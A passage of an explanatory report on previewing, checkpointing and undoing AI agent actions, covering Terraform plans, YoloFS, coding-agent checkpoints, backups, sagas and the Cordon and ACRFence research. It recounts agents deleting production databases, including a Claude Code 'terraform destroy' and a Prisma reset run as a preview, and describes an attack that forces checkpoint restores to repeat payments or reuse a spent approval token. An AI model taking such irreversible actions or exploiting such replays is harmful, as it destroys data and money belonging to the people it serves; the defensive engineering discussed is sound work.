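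| Trial in a separate copy | Errors and side effects inside the copy | Anything that depends on how production differs from the copy |
| Prediction by a language model | A likely outcome, even for a service with no dry run and no copy | Whether the prediction is right |

The best-known dry run comes from Terraform, a program by the company HashiCorp that sets up cloud servers, databases and networks from a written description. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains the steps:

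1. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the resources it manages.
2. The plan command compares the description with the existing resources and lists the differences, ending with a count such as "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".
3. The user can save this plan to a file and read it.
4. The apply command, given that file, carries out exactly those actions. Without a file, it makes a new plan and asks for approval.

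A program can preview a database change by making it in a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect only when the program confirms it. For example, the program can delete the records, count them and roll the transaction back, so nobody else sees the deletion. But the rollback cannot recall an email that the deletion triggered, and some databases, including MySQL, save changes to a table's structure immediately, so those changes can't be previewed this way.

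Dry runs can also be wrong. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that lists two changes when the apply step makes only one, because one of the values isn't known until the apply. That error is harmless, but missing permissions can cause a worse one. Some cloud providers return "not found" when a login lacks permission to read a resource. HashiCorp explains that Terraform then plans to create something that already exists. If the login behind the shop's preview couldn't read all the orders, the preview might report that no account had any, making a dangerous deletion look safe.

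### Effects instead of commands

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, lost its production database after approving a command he fully understood. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he describes asking Claude Code to set up a second site from a new laptop. He had left the Terraform state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of existing resources and planned to create about a hundred. He expected five or six and saw at once that something was wrong, but he had switched off approval prompts and the agent was already applying the plan.

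While the agent was deleting the unwanted resources, Grigorev copied over his real state file, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder. The agent then suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting the resources one by one. He agreed, thinking the command covered only the unwanted resources. With the real state file in place, it covered production, and it deleted the database and its backups. AWS still had a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore.

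A list of the command's effects would have included the production database. Reading the command more carefully would not have helped, because its text was the same before and after the state file changed.

Suppose the shop buys a rival and imports its customer list, which creates hundreds of duplicate accounts. The `close_account` tool allows only three closures per case, so staff write a bulk tool for this one job. The agent calls it with `source="import", match="name, postcode"`. Someone who sees only that call can check that it sounds sensible. The shop's preview shows this instead:

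| Item | Effect |
|---|---|
| System | Live shop, last order received 2 minutes ago |
| Accounts to close | 412 |
| Active accounts among them | 3, each with an order in the last 90 days |
| Store credit affected | $640 across 19 accounts |
| Recovery | Staff can restore all 412 for 30 days |

The three active accounts are the reason to stop, since they may belong to relatives who share a name and address. Staff can check them in a few minutes, then remove them from the list and approve the other 409.

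A preview that shows only a sample of the records would probably miss the problem. Ten accounts chosen at random from the 412 would include at least one of the three only about 7% of the time. The preview therefore has to check every record for warning signs, and someone has to decide beforehand what those signs are. Even then, the preview cannot show whether the 409 inactive accounts are really duplicates.

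The shop's own program should write the preview from the database. If an agent that had misunderstood the task wrote it, the preview would describe what the agent believed it was about to do, which could differ from what would happen.

### When the plan goes stale

Records can change between the preview and the action, so the shop can apply the version check from `close_account` to the whole batch:

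1. The preview tool stores the ID and version number of each account under a plan number.
2. A person approves that plan.
3. The apply tool accepts only the plan number, and refuses a plan that has expired or that the agent has already used.
4. In a single database operation, it compares the versions and closes the accounts.

Storing the search instead of the list of accounts would cause the apply tool to also close accounts that began to match after the approval.

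Terraform has a similar check. A reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each state file has a lineage, an identifier that stays the same throughout its history, and a serial, a number that rises with every new version. A saved plan includes both, and Terraform applies the plan only if they exactly match those in the latest state file.

If Grigorev's agent had saved its plan for deleting the leftovers before the real state file arrived, Terraform would almost certainly have refused to apply it afterwards, because the two state files had separate histories. Running `terraform destroy` directly did not provide this protection, because it makes a new plan from whatever state file is present.

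The check covers only the state file. If someone changes a server through the cloud provider's dashboard, the file stays the same until Terraform next updates it, so an outdated plan can still pass. The shop's plan doesn't have this gap, because the version numbers are on the accounts themselves.

Large plans go stale quickly. If each of the 409 accounts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing on a given day, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will have changed by the next day. The shop can skip the changed accounts and close the rest, because the closures don't depend on each other. Terraform's resources often depend on each other, so it makes sense for Terraform to refuse the whole plan.

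After a refusal, the agent should not make a new plan and apply it straight away, because that would defeat the check. Someone has to see what has changed first. Terraform cannot compare two plans directly, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing the text. The shop could let a new plan run without a second approval only if every closure in it was also in the approved plan.

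File edits go stale in the same way. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 640 code edits on 224 files. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that located their target by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed without corrupting the file, so the agent could reread it and retry.

### Simulating the tools

Many outside services offer neither a dry run nor a copy, so researchers have used language models to simulate those services. Ruan and colleagues released an early example, ToolEmu, in 2023 to test agents before they get real tools. Each test case contains a set of tools and a harmless request that leaves out something important. For the shop, the request could be "close my old account" from a customer with two accounts. The agent makes its calls as usual, but GPT-4 writes the replies. In an adversarial mode, GPT-4 also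 sets up situations in which a careless assumption causes harm.

ToolEmu covers 36 toolkits and 144 test cases. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox, and people judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found to be realistic. The remaining 31.2% is the share of reported failures that people did not confirm. The review calls this a false positive rate, which is misleading because it doesn't measure how often ToolEmu raises a false alarm about a safe agent.

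Later work has mostly either replaced the model that improvises tool replies with a more fixed simulation or judged the agent's actions earlier. *MCP-Persona* (2026) writes the simulated tools as program code and compares their replies with recordings of the real tools. *SafeToolBench* (2025) judges an agent's planned calls before any of them run. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reuses ToolEmu's cases to test whether agents become safer when they can quit a task.

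Other researchers use simulation during live tasks. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an agent about to click "Purchase" first has a model predict the next page, and changes its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent test and correct its tool calls in a simulation before making the real ones. *SafePred* (2026) and *SeerGuard* (2026) predict the consequences of an action on a computer or phone screen and intervene if those consequences look unsafe.

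All of this depends on whether models can predict changes, and *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found that they are poor at it. Seven models were given a tool's code, the current state and a call, and asked to predict the tool's reply and the new state. They got the state right at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. On calls that made five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time. Four of the models often predicted exactly the right reply but the wrong state, as if a tool reported "account closed" after closing someone else's account.

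The test is strict because one wrong timestamp counts as a failure and the models had no extended time to reason. But it also supplied the complete state, which made the task easier. A model that sees only the shop agent's conversation cannot find out that three of the 412 accounts are active.

Even a correct prediction may not help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents behind a gate that blocked actions predicted to turn out badly. On digital office tasks, the gate raised all four agent models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell by up to 8 points for three of them, and the gate used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed with confirmed safety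 rose for one model and fell for the other three.

The researchers then replaced one model's predictions with irrelevant text. Its safety score on the office tasks rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they ran each action in a sandbox copy and used the real result, the safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 using the model's predictions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent. Another, simpler explanation for the sandbox result is that the sandbox checks one action at a time, and the agent can still go wrong later.

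### Checks before steps that change something

*SABER* (2025) doesn't predict the outcome. It adds checks to the few steps that change anything, which made up 14% to 18% of steps in simulated customer service tasks. It uses a second model to do the following:

1. Decide whether the agent's proposed call would change anything. If not, the call runs.
2. Before such a call, remind the agent of the rules that apply.
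3. Describe the call to the user in plain language, including its intended effects, and ask for confirmation.
4. Pass the answer to the agent, which makes the call or revises it.

It also summarises older parts of the conversation and keeps only the relevant ones, so that confirmations don't fill the agent's context.

The researchers chose these steps because of how tasks failed. Each extra or missing action that changed something cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. An extra lookup generally made much less difference. However, the benchmark mainly judges success by comparing the final database with the expected one, so an extra refund nearly always counts as a failure, while an extra lookup usually can't because it leaves the database unchanged.

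The safeguard's own results are better evidence. On the researchers' corrected version of the benchmark, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 8.2 points on the airline tasks, and the reminder alone and the confirmation alone each added about 10 points for Qwen3-Thinking there. The reminder requires nothing from the user, so the shop could adopt it first.

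The user who confirmed each action was simulated by another language model. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the original benchmark and found that the simulated users made agents look more successful. Simulated customers also have no reason to cheat, whereas the shop agent's customers would be confirming their own refunds. They might correct a wrong order number but would be less likely to object to a $50 refund they weren't owed.

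The approval also doesn't bind the agent to a particular action. After the user responds, the agent's next call runs without another check, a choice the researchers made to prevent endless confirmations. If a customer answers "yes, but only the blue one", nobody confirms the revised call. A plan number would fix this, since any change would require a new plan.

### When staging and production get mixed up

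A staging environment lets the operator carry out the whole action and look at the result, but the trial is informative only where the environment resembles production. If the shop's staging system holds 200 invented customers who all have different names, the bulk tool finds no duplicates and passes the trial. *SABER* (2026), an unrelated benchmark with the same name, tests coding agents in isolated workspaces and acknowledges that these lack the cloud permissions, multiple users and long-running services of real systems. A trial in such a workspace would not have revealed that PocketOS's token for web domains could delete a volume.

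Copying production data into staging makes the trial more realistic, but if the copy contains real email addresses and staging can reach the shop's mail server, a test of 409 closures could send 409 real emails.

The agent can also mistake production for the copy. In July 2026 a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal project's database within ten minutes. *Incident 1676* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, quotes the start of the post, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) gives the details, also based on the developer's account. The agent ran Prisma's `migrate diff` command with the live database's address as the "shadow" database, the scratch database that older versions of Prisma erase without confirmation. The command reset all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

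The agent destroyed the data while running a preview, using a command meant to compare two versions of a database's structure. Operators should therefore check what a preview command does before classifying it as read-only. The agent also had full access to production. A login without permission to delete tables would have stopped the reset regardless of the agent's judgment.

Grigorev had no such boundary either, because his development and production systems shared one Terraform state file and a single command could destroy both. He has since put the new site in a separate Terraform project and turned on deletion protection for the database. He kept everything in one cloud account because he works alone, but says a team should use separate accounts so that an agent working in development cannot reach production.

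The shop can also store a label inside each database, such as "production", and have its bulk tools read it before changing anything. The check still works if someone pastes the wrong address into a setting. A staging copy made from production would inherit the label, so the tools would not run there until someone changed the label.

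## Snapshots, checkpoints and undo

A login that keeps the agent out of production can't protect the systems that the agent has to change. For those, the shop needs snapshots, saved copies of state to which it can return a system. Copying everything each time would be slow and expensive, so many systems use copy-on-write:

1. The snapshot copies nothing at first and only records where the existing data is on the disk.
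2. When a program changes some of the data, the system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot.
3. To restore the snapshot, the system switches back to the old versions.

A snapshot therefore takes up only about as much space as the data that has changed since it was taken. If the shop's database occupies 100 GB and 1 GB of it changes each day, seven daily snapshots need about 7 GB, while seven full copies would need 700 GB.

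| Method | How it saves state | What to watch for in a restore |
|---|---|---|
| File-system snapshot, as in ZFS or Btrfs | Copy-on-write for a disk or a folder | It undoes everyone's changes, not only the agent's |
| Version control, as in Git | A saved version of the files at each commit | It misses uncommitted work, ignored files and everything outside the project |
| Database point-in-time recovery | A full copy plus a log of every later change, which the system replays up to a chosen moment | It undoes every change after that moment |
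| Database branch | A copy-on-write copy that the agent can change while the original stays as it is | Discarding the branch does not undo effects outside the database |
| Virtual-machine image | The whole disk of a simulated computer, with its programs and settings | It misses data that the machine keeps on other servers |

Point-in-time recovery gives the most precise choice of restore point. If the agent ran a bad command at 14:32:10, staff can restore the database to its state one second earlier. A branch is more useful before a change is made to the live database. The shop could let the agent close 409 duplicate accounts on a branch, check the result, and either discard the branch or make the same change to the live database.

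### Files, databases and the agent's memory

A single task can change files, a database and the agent's record of what it has done. Restoring only one of them can leave it inconsistent with the other two.

Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that cover all three on Replit, an online platform whose agent builds and runs apps. By default, however, a rollback leaves the database unchanged, which protects data users have entered since the snapshot. But if the agent renamed a database column and updated the code that reads it, rolling back only the code leaves a program that refers to a column that no longer exists. Users can tick an option to roll back the development database too, but the production database needs a separate point-in-time restore.

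Anthropic explains that Claude Code lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files leaves the conversation describing edits that are gone, and the agent may build on them. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent with no record of changes that are still on the disk. Restoring both avoids the mismatch but also removes the agent's record of its mistake, so the agent may well repeat it. After a restore, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, proposes the original tool call again, which the user can run, change or ignore, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. Restoring the shop agent's conversation to a point before it paid a refund could lead it to pay the refund again.

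Some agents also keep notes between sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works related to such agents and found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback. Those 27 include works that restore a stored fact, unwind a half-finished task or reverse an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest kind. Deleting a bad note is often not enough, because systems seldom correct what they derived from it. If the shop agent noted that a father and son were the same customer and later summarized its notes, deleting the note would leave the error in the summary.

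### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that tries to make undo routine for files on the user's own machine. It sits between the agent and the ordinary file system, and every command the agent runs has to go through it, including shell commands and unfamiliar scripts.

YoloFS keeps the agent's changes out of the user's files without interrupting the agent's work. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and sends the edits to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. She can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent can't commit or discard them.

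YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and tells the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS records every change in order in a journal and replays the relevant part to rebuild the earlier state. Going back erases nothing from the journal, so the user can still inspect the abandoned changes, and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake. A ZFS rollback, by contrast, discards everything after the snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

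Undo doesn't help once a program has read a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. The user can set a file or folder to allow, read-only, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A folder's rule applies to everything inside it that has no rule of its own. When a command needs permission for a path, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user. She can save her answer as a rule, so the rules become more exact as the work goes on. If a malicious package tried to read her login key during `cargo build`, she would see a request for the key file, which is much easier to judge than the build command.

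Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 11 small projects, each with an ordinary-looking command that also did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in one. Codex asked for permission in all 11, but its prompts showed only the command, not the damage it would do.

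With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 cases, without being told to look for it. In the other three, the damage resembled part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent treated this as normal. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but the tests don't show whether a user would have, because a program answered the prompts. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to spot there than in a project with thousands of files.

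On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a folder, the question was whether YoloFS got in the way.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS halved Claude Code's interruptions, but Codex did as well with its own sandbox. The interruption count includes only questions that stop the agent, not the user's review at the end. A user who committed the changes without reviewing them would have lost files in the three projects where the agent didn't notice a problem. The slowdown was small, as reading and writing a large file stayed within 2% of the ordinary Linux file system's speed.

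On commit, YoloFS replaces each changed file on disk with its own copy. If the user has edited that file in the meantime, the commit could overwrite that edit. Ordinary backups have the same problem.

### Undoing a mistake after someone else's edit

Suppose the agent changes the price of a mug from $12 to $2 in the shop's price list. An hour later, a colleague raises the price of a lamp from $40 to $45 elsewhere in the file. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an edit like the agent's. One restores the whole file from the snapshot. Another does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a three-way merge, which works like this:

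1. It compares the file as the agent left it with the current file. The difference is the colleague's work.
2. It applies that difference to the snapshot, which gives a $12 mug and a $45 lamp.
3. If the colleague and the agent changed the same line, it leaves the file alone for a person to sort out.

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
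| None | Mistake undone | Mistake undone | Mistake undone |
| In a separate paragraph | Mistake undone, later edit erased | Nothing changed, a person decides | Mistake undone, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Mistake undone, later edit erased | Nothing changed, a person decides | Nothing changed, a person decides |

The results were the same for all four text files they tried.

Git's undo commands can fail in similar ways. A soft reset moves the project's history back one commit and leaves the files alone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a soft reset after an ordinary commit by the agent restored everything they measured. But when the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the reset restored the files and history but not the markers that show a merge in progress. The next commit would then look like ordinary work, and Git would have no record that the two lines of work had been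 joined. In another test, a contributor added a commit after the agent's, so going back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's mistake. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

In a database, dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added to it. The database then matched its original state, so a test that compared only the two states would have passed. The safest undo changed a single value under a condition, such as "set the mug's price to $12 if it is still $2". This restored the value, kept later changes to other rows, and did nothing if someone had already changed the same row.

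Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening a tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich text editor was lost in all three. An agent that fills in web forms therefore can't rely on the browser to recover unsaved text from a closed tab.

The researchers picked these cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the tests show that the failures happen but not how often. The tests also don't cover two people writing at the same moment, because the later edits always came after the agent had finished.

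### Checkpoints in coding agents

Many coding agents now take snapshots automatically and call them checkpoints. GitHub (2025) added them to Copilot in VS Code, where they restore files and chat history. How a product detects changes largely determines what its checkpoints leave out.

Claude Code takes a checkpoint before each user prompt and records the files that its own editing tools change. According to Anthropic, it does not track files that shell commands change. This is a serious gap because the agent normally deletes files with shell commands, as Zhong and colleagues list no deletion tool among its built-in ones. A rewind can therefore restore a file that the agent edited badly, but often not one it deleted.

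Claude Code also leaves out edits by most subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. It skips files that are links to a copy stored elsewhere, and normally misses changes the user makes by hand. It keeps file copies for the latest 100 checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Cursor likewise records the agent's changes and not manual edits. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* says that version 3 makes a checkpoint for every prompt that changes code. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a user reports that restoring a checkpoint undid the main agent's work but not its subagents'. Cloud and background agents have no restore button by design, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*. Users in *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing* reported that the button was missing from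 some 2026 versions, and a reply there advised committing to Git before long agent sessions. These individual reports don't show how common the faults are.

Other products keep a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own. Because it compares the files themselves, it can pick up a change whichever program made it. Cline saves a version after every tool use, including shell commands, and includes files that the project's own Git history doesn't track. Gemini CLI saves versions only if the user has turned checkpointing on. IBM says its coding agent, Bob, leaves out files that the project tells Git to ignore, as well as those in Git's large file storage system. Ignored files often contain passwords and local settings, and there may be no other copy. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, tracks only files in the working directory that change during the session.

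Given these differences, a quick test is more informative than the label "checkpoint". A user can have the agent delete a scratch file with a shell command and then see whether she can restore it.

### What makes a copy a backup

Checkpoints are convenient for undoing small mistakes, but they are often stored on the same machine as the agent. Google states that Gemini CLI keeps all its checkpoint data on the local machine, so an agent that wipes the disk also wipes the checkpoints. Git has the same weakness because its history is in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. A copy should meet three conditions to count as a backup against agent mistakes.

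1. No credential within the agent's reach can delete it. The PocketOS backups failed this test. The shop can have a separate program, with its own login, fetch copies of the database into an account that the agent can't access. Some storage services can also refuse to delete a file before a set date, whoever asks.
2. Someone has restored from it. A backup program can report success every night while it skips a table or saves an empty file. Once a month, staff can restore the latest copy into a separate database, compare the number of orders with the live system, open a few accounts and note how long it took. They should never test by restoring over the live database.
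3. It is recent enough that the shop can afford to lose whatever has changed since.

The shop also needs older copies. If it keeps only seven daily snapshots and notices damage to its address book ten days after it occurred, all seven contain the damage.

### Hourly and daily snapshots in the shop

How recent is recent enough depends on what it costs to rebuild the missing data. Suppose the shop takes 2,400 orders a day, or 100 an hour around the clock. If a restore loses an order, staff can piece it together from payment records and emails in five minutes, which costs $2. The expected loss from restoring the whole database is then:

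expected loss = (interval ÷ 2 + delay) × 100 orders per hour × $2

The interval is the time between snapshots. A mistake is equally likely at any point in it, so on average a mistake happens half an interval after the last snapshot. The delay is how long the shop keeps taking orders before it notices the mistake and restores the database.

If the agent deletes the whole database, the shop stops working and staff would notice almost immediately. If it instead puts wrong addresses in thousands of accounts, orders keep coming in, and staff might take ten hours to notice.

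| Backup | Database deleted, noticed at once | Wrong addresses, noticed after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Daily snapshot | $2,400 on average, $4,800 at worst | $4,400 on average |
| Hourly snapshot | $100 on average, $200 at worst | $2,100 on average |
| Change log copied every minute | Under $2 on average | About $2,000 on average |

Taking snapshots hourly instead of daily cuts the loss after a deletion by a factor of 24. It cuts the loss after the address mistake only by about half, because $2,000 of that loss comes from orders placed after the mistake. More frequent snapshots can't reduce that part.

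The shop can avoid it by restoring individual addresses instead of the whole database. Staff load a copy of the snapshot alongside the live system, find the accounts the agent changed, and copy back each old address only if the current one is still what the agent wrote. No orders disappear, and customers who have already corrected their addresses keep the corrections. This requires a log of the agent's changes, which the shop should store where the agent can't edit it.

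If the agent destroys the whole database once every two years, the shop can expect to lose $1,200 a year with daily snapshots and $50 with hourly ones. Switching to hourly snapshots is therefore worth up to $1,150 a year, and with copy-on-write it should cost much less than that.

The snapshot interval matters far less when restoring single accounts. If the agent permanently deletes 20 accounts a day and 1% of those deletions are mistakes, it wrongly deletes 73 accounts a year. A customer who orders every 50 days has about a 1% chance of having ordered since the last daily snapshot, so restoring those accounts from daily snapshots would lose less than one order a year.

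## Outside services: transactions and compensating actions

A snapshot restores only what the shop stores. If staff restore the database after a wrong refund, the customer still has the $50 and the email about it, and the shop has lost its record of both. The usual remedy for changes in another company's systems is a compensating action, a separate action that makes up for the earlier one.

### Sagas

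A database transaction makes several changes succeed or fail together, but only across systems that take part in it. Separate companies could in principle do the same with a two-phase commit, in which each participant guarantees that it can make its change and then waits for the signal to go ahead. But a payment company is unlikely to let a shop's agent keep its systems waiting.

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a looser arrangement for long-running tasks. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to agents. It works like this:

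1. Divide the task into steps T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes.
2. Pair each step with a compensating action: C1 for T1, C2 for T2, and so on.
3. If step Tj fails, run the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from C(j−1) back to C1.

Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged him twice, but his son, who has the same name and address, placed the second order. The agent refunds that order, closes the son's account and tries to email the father. The email tool blocks the message because the email address on the refunded order differs from the one the father wrote from.

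| Step | Action | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $50 to the son's card | Charge the card again, if the son agrees | The son refuses and the shop loses $50 |
| 2 | Close the son's account | Restore the account | The son could not log in for a while |
| 3 | Email the father (fails) | None needed | Nothing, since no email went out |

The saga restores the account before charging the card, which matters if the shop keeps the son's card details with his account. Steps without a compensating action, such as the email, should come after everything else that might fail.

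Some failures just need to be retried. If the email had failed only because the mail server was down, and the refund and closure were correct, running the saga backwards would take $50 from a customer who was owed it. The shop needs to distinguish such failures from those that cast doubt on earlier steps.

A saga also exposes half-finished work, because each step takes effect immediately. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents, under which effects become visible only after all the required steps and checks succeed. Even under this definition, only recoverable effects are guaranteed to be rolled back or compensated.

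### When a call times out

A saga depends on knowing which steps succeeded. Suppose the agent requests a refund and gets no answer. The payment company may never have received the request, may have paid and failed to deliver its reply, or may still be working on it. If the agent tries again, it may refund the customer twice, but if it moves on, she may get nothing.

An idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request, solves much of this problem. The provider stores the key when it accepts the request and does not repeat the action if another request arrives with the same key. However, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that the provider may treat a retry as a new request once the key expires, and that a record on the caller's side can't replace a missing feature on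 the provider's side.

Looking up the refund is less reliable than it seems. "Not found" may mean that the provider's records lag behind its payments, or that the original request is still in progress and will pay later. The refund tool can handle a timeout as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, create the key and save it in the shop's database.
2. After a timeout, repeat the request with the same key if the key is still valid.
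3. Otherwise, look up the refund. If it exists, the step is complete.
4. If it doesn't, wait until the provider's stated limits for processing requests and updating records have passed, then look again. Only then send a new request.
5. If the provider states no such limits, give the case to staff.

Meanwhile the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the refund, but it shouldn't tell the customer that the money is on its way.

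Zhu and colleagues tested whether a planning program could choose better than three simpler sets of rules when deciding whether to check, wait, retry, compensate or hand over. In 37 simulated cases, the program and each set of rules completed 28 with enough evidence to be sure of success. Planning gained little except a small saving in invented fees.

They then compared two small language models with and without the planner's advice. The models completed 30 of 58 cases with advice and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. A separate check blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The planner knew every way the simulated provider could behave, which no real shop does, and the models never received advice from the simpler rules. The result still favours putting the timeout procedure in the tool's code, since these models chose poorly on their own.

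### How restoring a checkpoint can repeat a payment

An idempotency key won't prevent a duplicate payment if the model makes up a new key when it retries. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob using a random reference generated by the model. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The checkpoint has no record of the payment, so the model generates a new reference and pays again. The bank accepts both transfers as valid, and Bob receives $1,000. He can repeat this for as long as the harness keeps restoring the agent. Turning off random sampling doesn't reliably prevent the attack, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the model's output.

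Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the trials show how the duplication happens but not how often it would happen in practice. They also found user reports of related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. For example, CrewAI agents ran twice and resent emails, and retries in n8n repeated charges.

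A restored checkpoint can bring back used permissions too. In a second attack, a manager gives an employee a single-use token that approves deleting one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both deletions succeeded when the service checked only that the token was genuine. The service rejected the reused token when it kept a list of used tokens.

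ACRFence, the defence they propose, would log every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare new calls with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times:

- If the call has the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the call.
- If the call differs, for example in the recipient, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.
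- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have not built it, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge calls or be tricked by an attack. It could easily mistake two genuine $50 refunds to one customer for a repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) develops the same replay-or-branch rule into a formal contract for how agent software should resume.

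The shop can prevent the duplicate refund more simply. If `refund_charge` builds the key from the charge ID, a restored agent sends the same key again, whatever the model writes. Since keys expire, the tool should also mark the charge as refunded in the shop's database and refuse a second request. Restoring the agent's conversation doesn't erase that mark.

### Holding effects back until the whole task passes a check

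Compensation would be unnecessary if the mistake came to light before anything left the shop. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction:

1. Changes to local files go into shadow state, a separate working copy much like the one in YoloFS.
2. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox and wait there, each with its destination, its content and an idempotency key.
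3. Cordon records the lineage of the data, meaning which earlier results went into each new result, file or message.
4. It then checks the local changes, the outbox and the lineage together against the operator's rules and the user's permissions.
5. If they pass, Cordon commits the task by updating the real files and releasing the outbox. If they fail, it aborts and discards both. An action that needs a person's approval stays in the outbox until it gets it.

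Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each call looks routine, and a filter searching the message for the exact key could miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon can stop the message because the lineage connects it to the logs.

If the shop's agent worked this way, the son's refund would still be in the outbox when the address check failed and his account would still be open, so there would be nothing to compensate. But a wrong refund that looked ordinary would pass the final check, and Cordon would release it at once because it imposes no set delay. The method also doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs an outside reply, such as a booking reference, to continue.

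Even after a successful check, the payment may go through while the email fails. Cordon can't make actions at separate companies succeed or fail together, so it tracks each release. After a crash, it resends an action only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Otherwise it marks the action for review or compensation.

To test Cordon, Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent committed a violation in all 45. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped 14 of these violations, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage, while Cordon stopped all 45.

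This is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. The researchers built both the workflows and the adapters, and their definition of a violation comes from the rules Cordon enforces. They also tested each kind of defence on only its own five workflows, so the 14 is a total across nine separate defences. An operator would probably use several together, which the researchers did not test. The results do illustrate how a check on single calls can miss a violation spread across several calls.

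Cordon's overhead seems moderate. When a person approved every flagged action in the 45 workflows, the mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. On subsets of two standard benchmarks without planned violations, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it. It scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% both times on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Those scores measure completed tasks and don't show how often Cordon interrupted them.

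### Who writes the compensation

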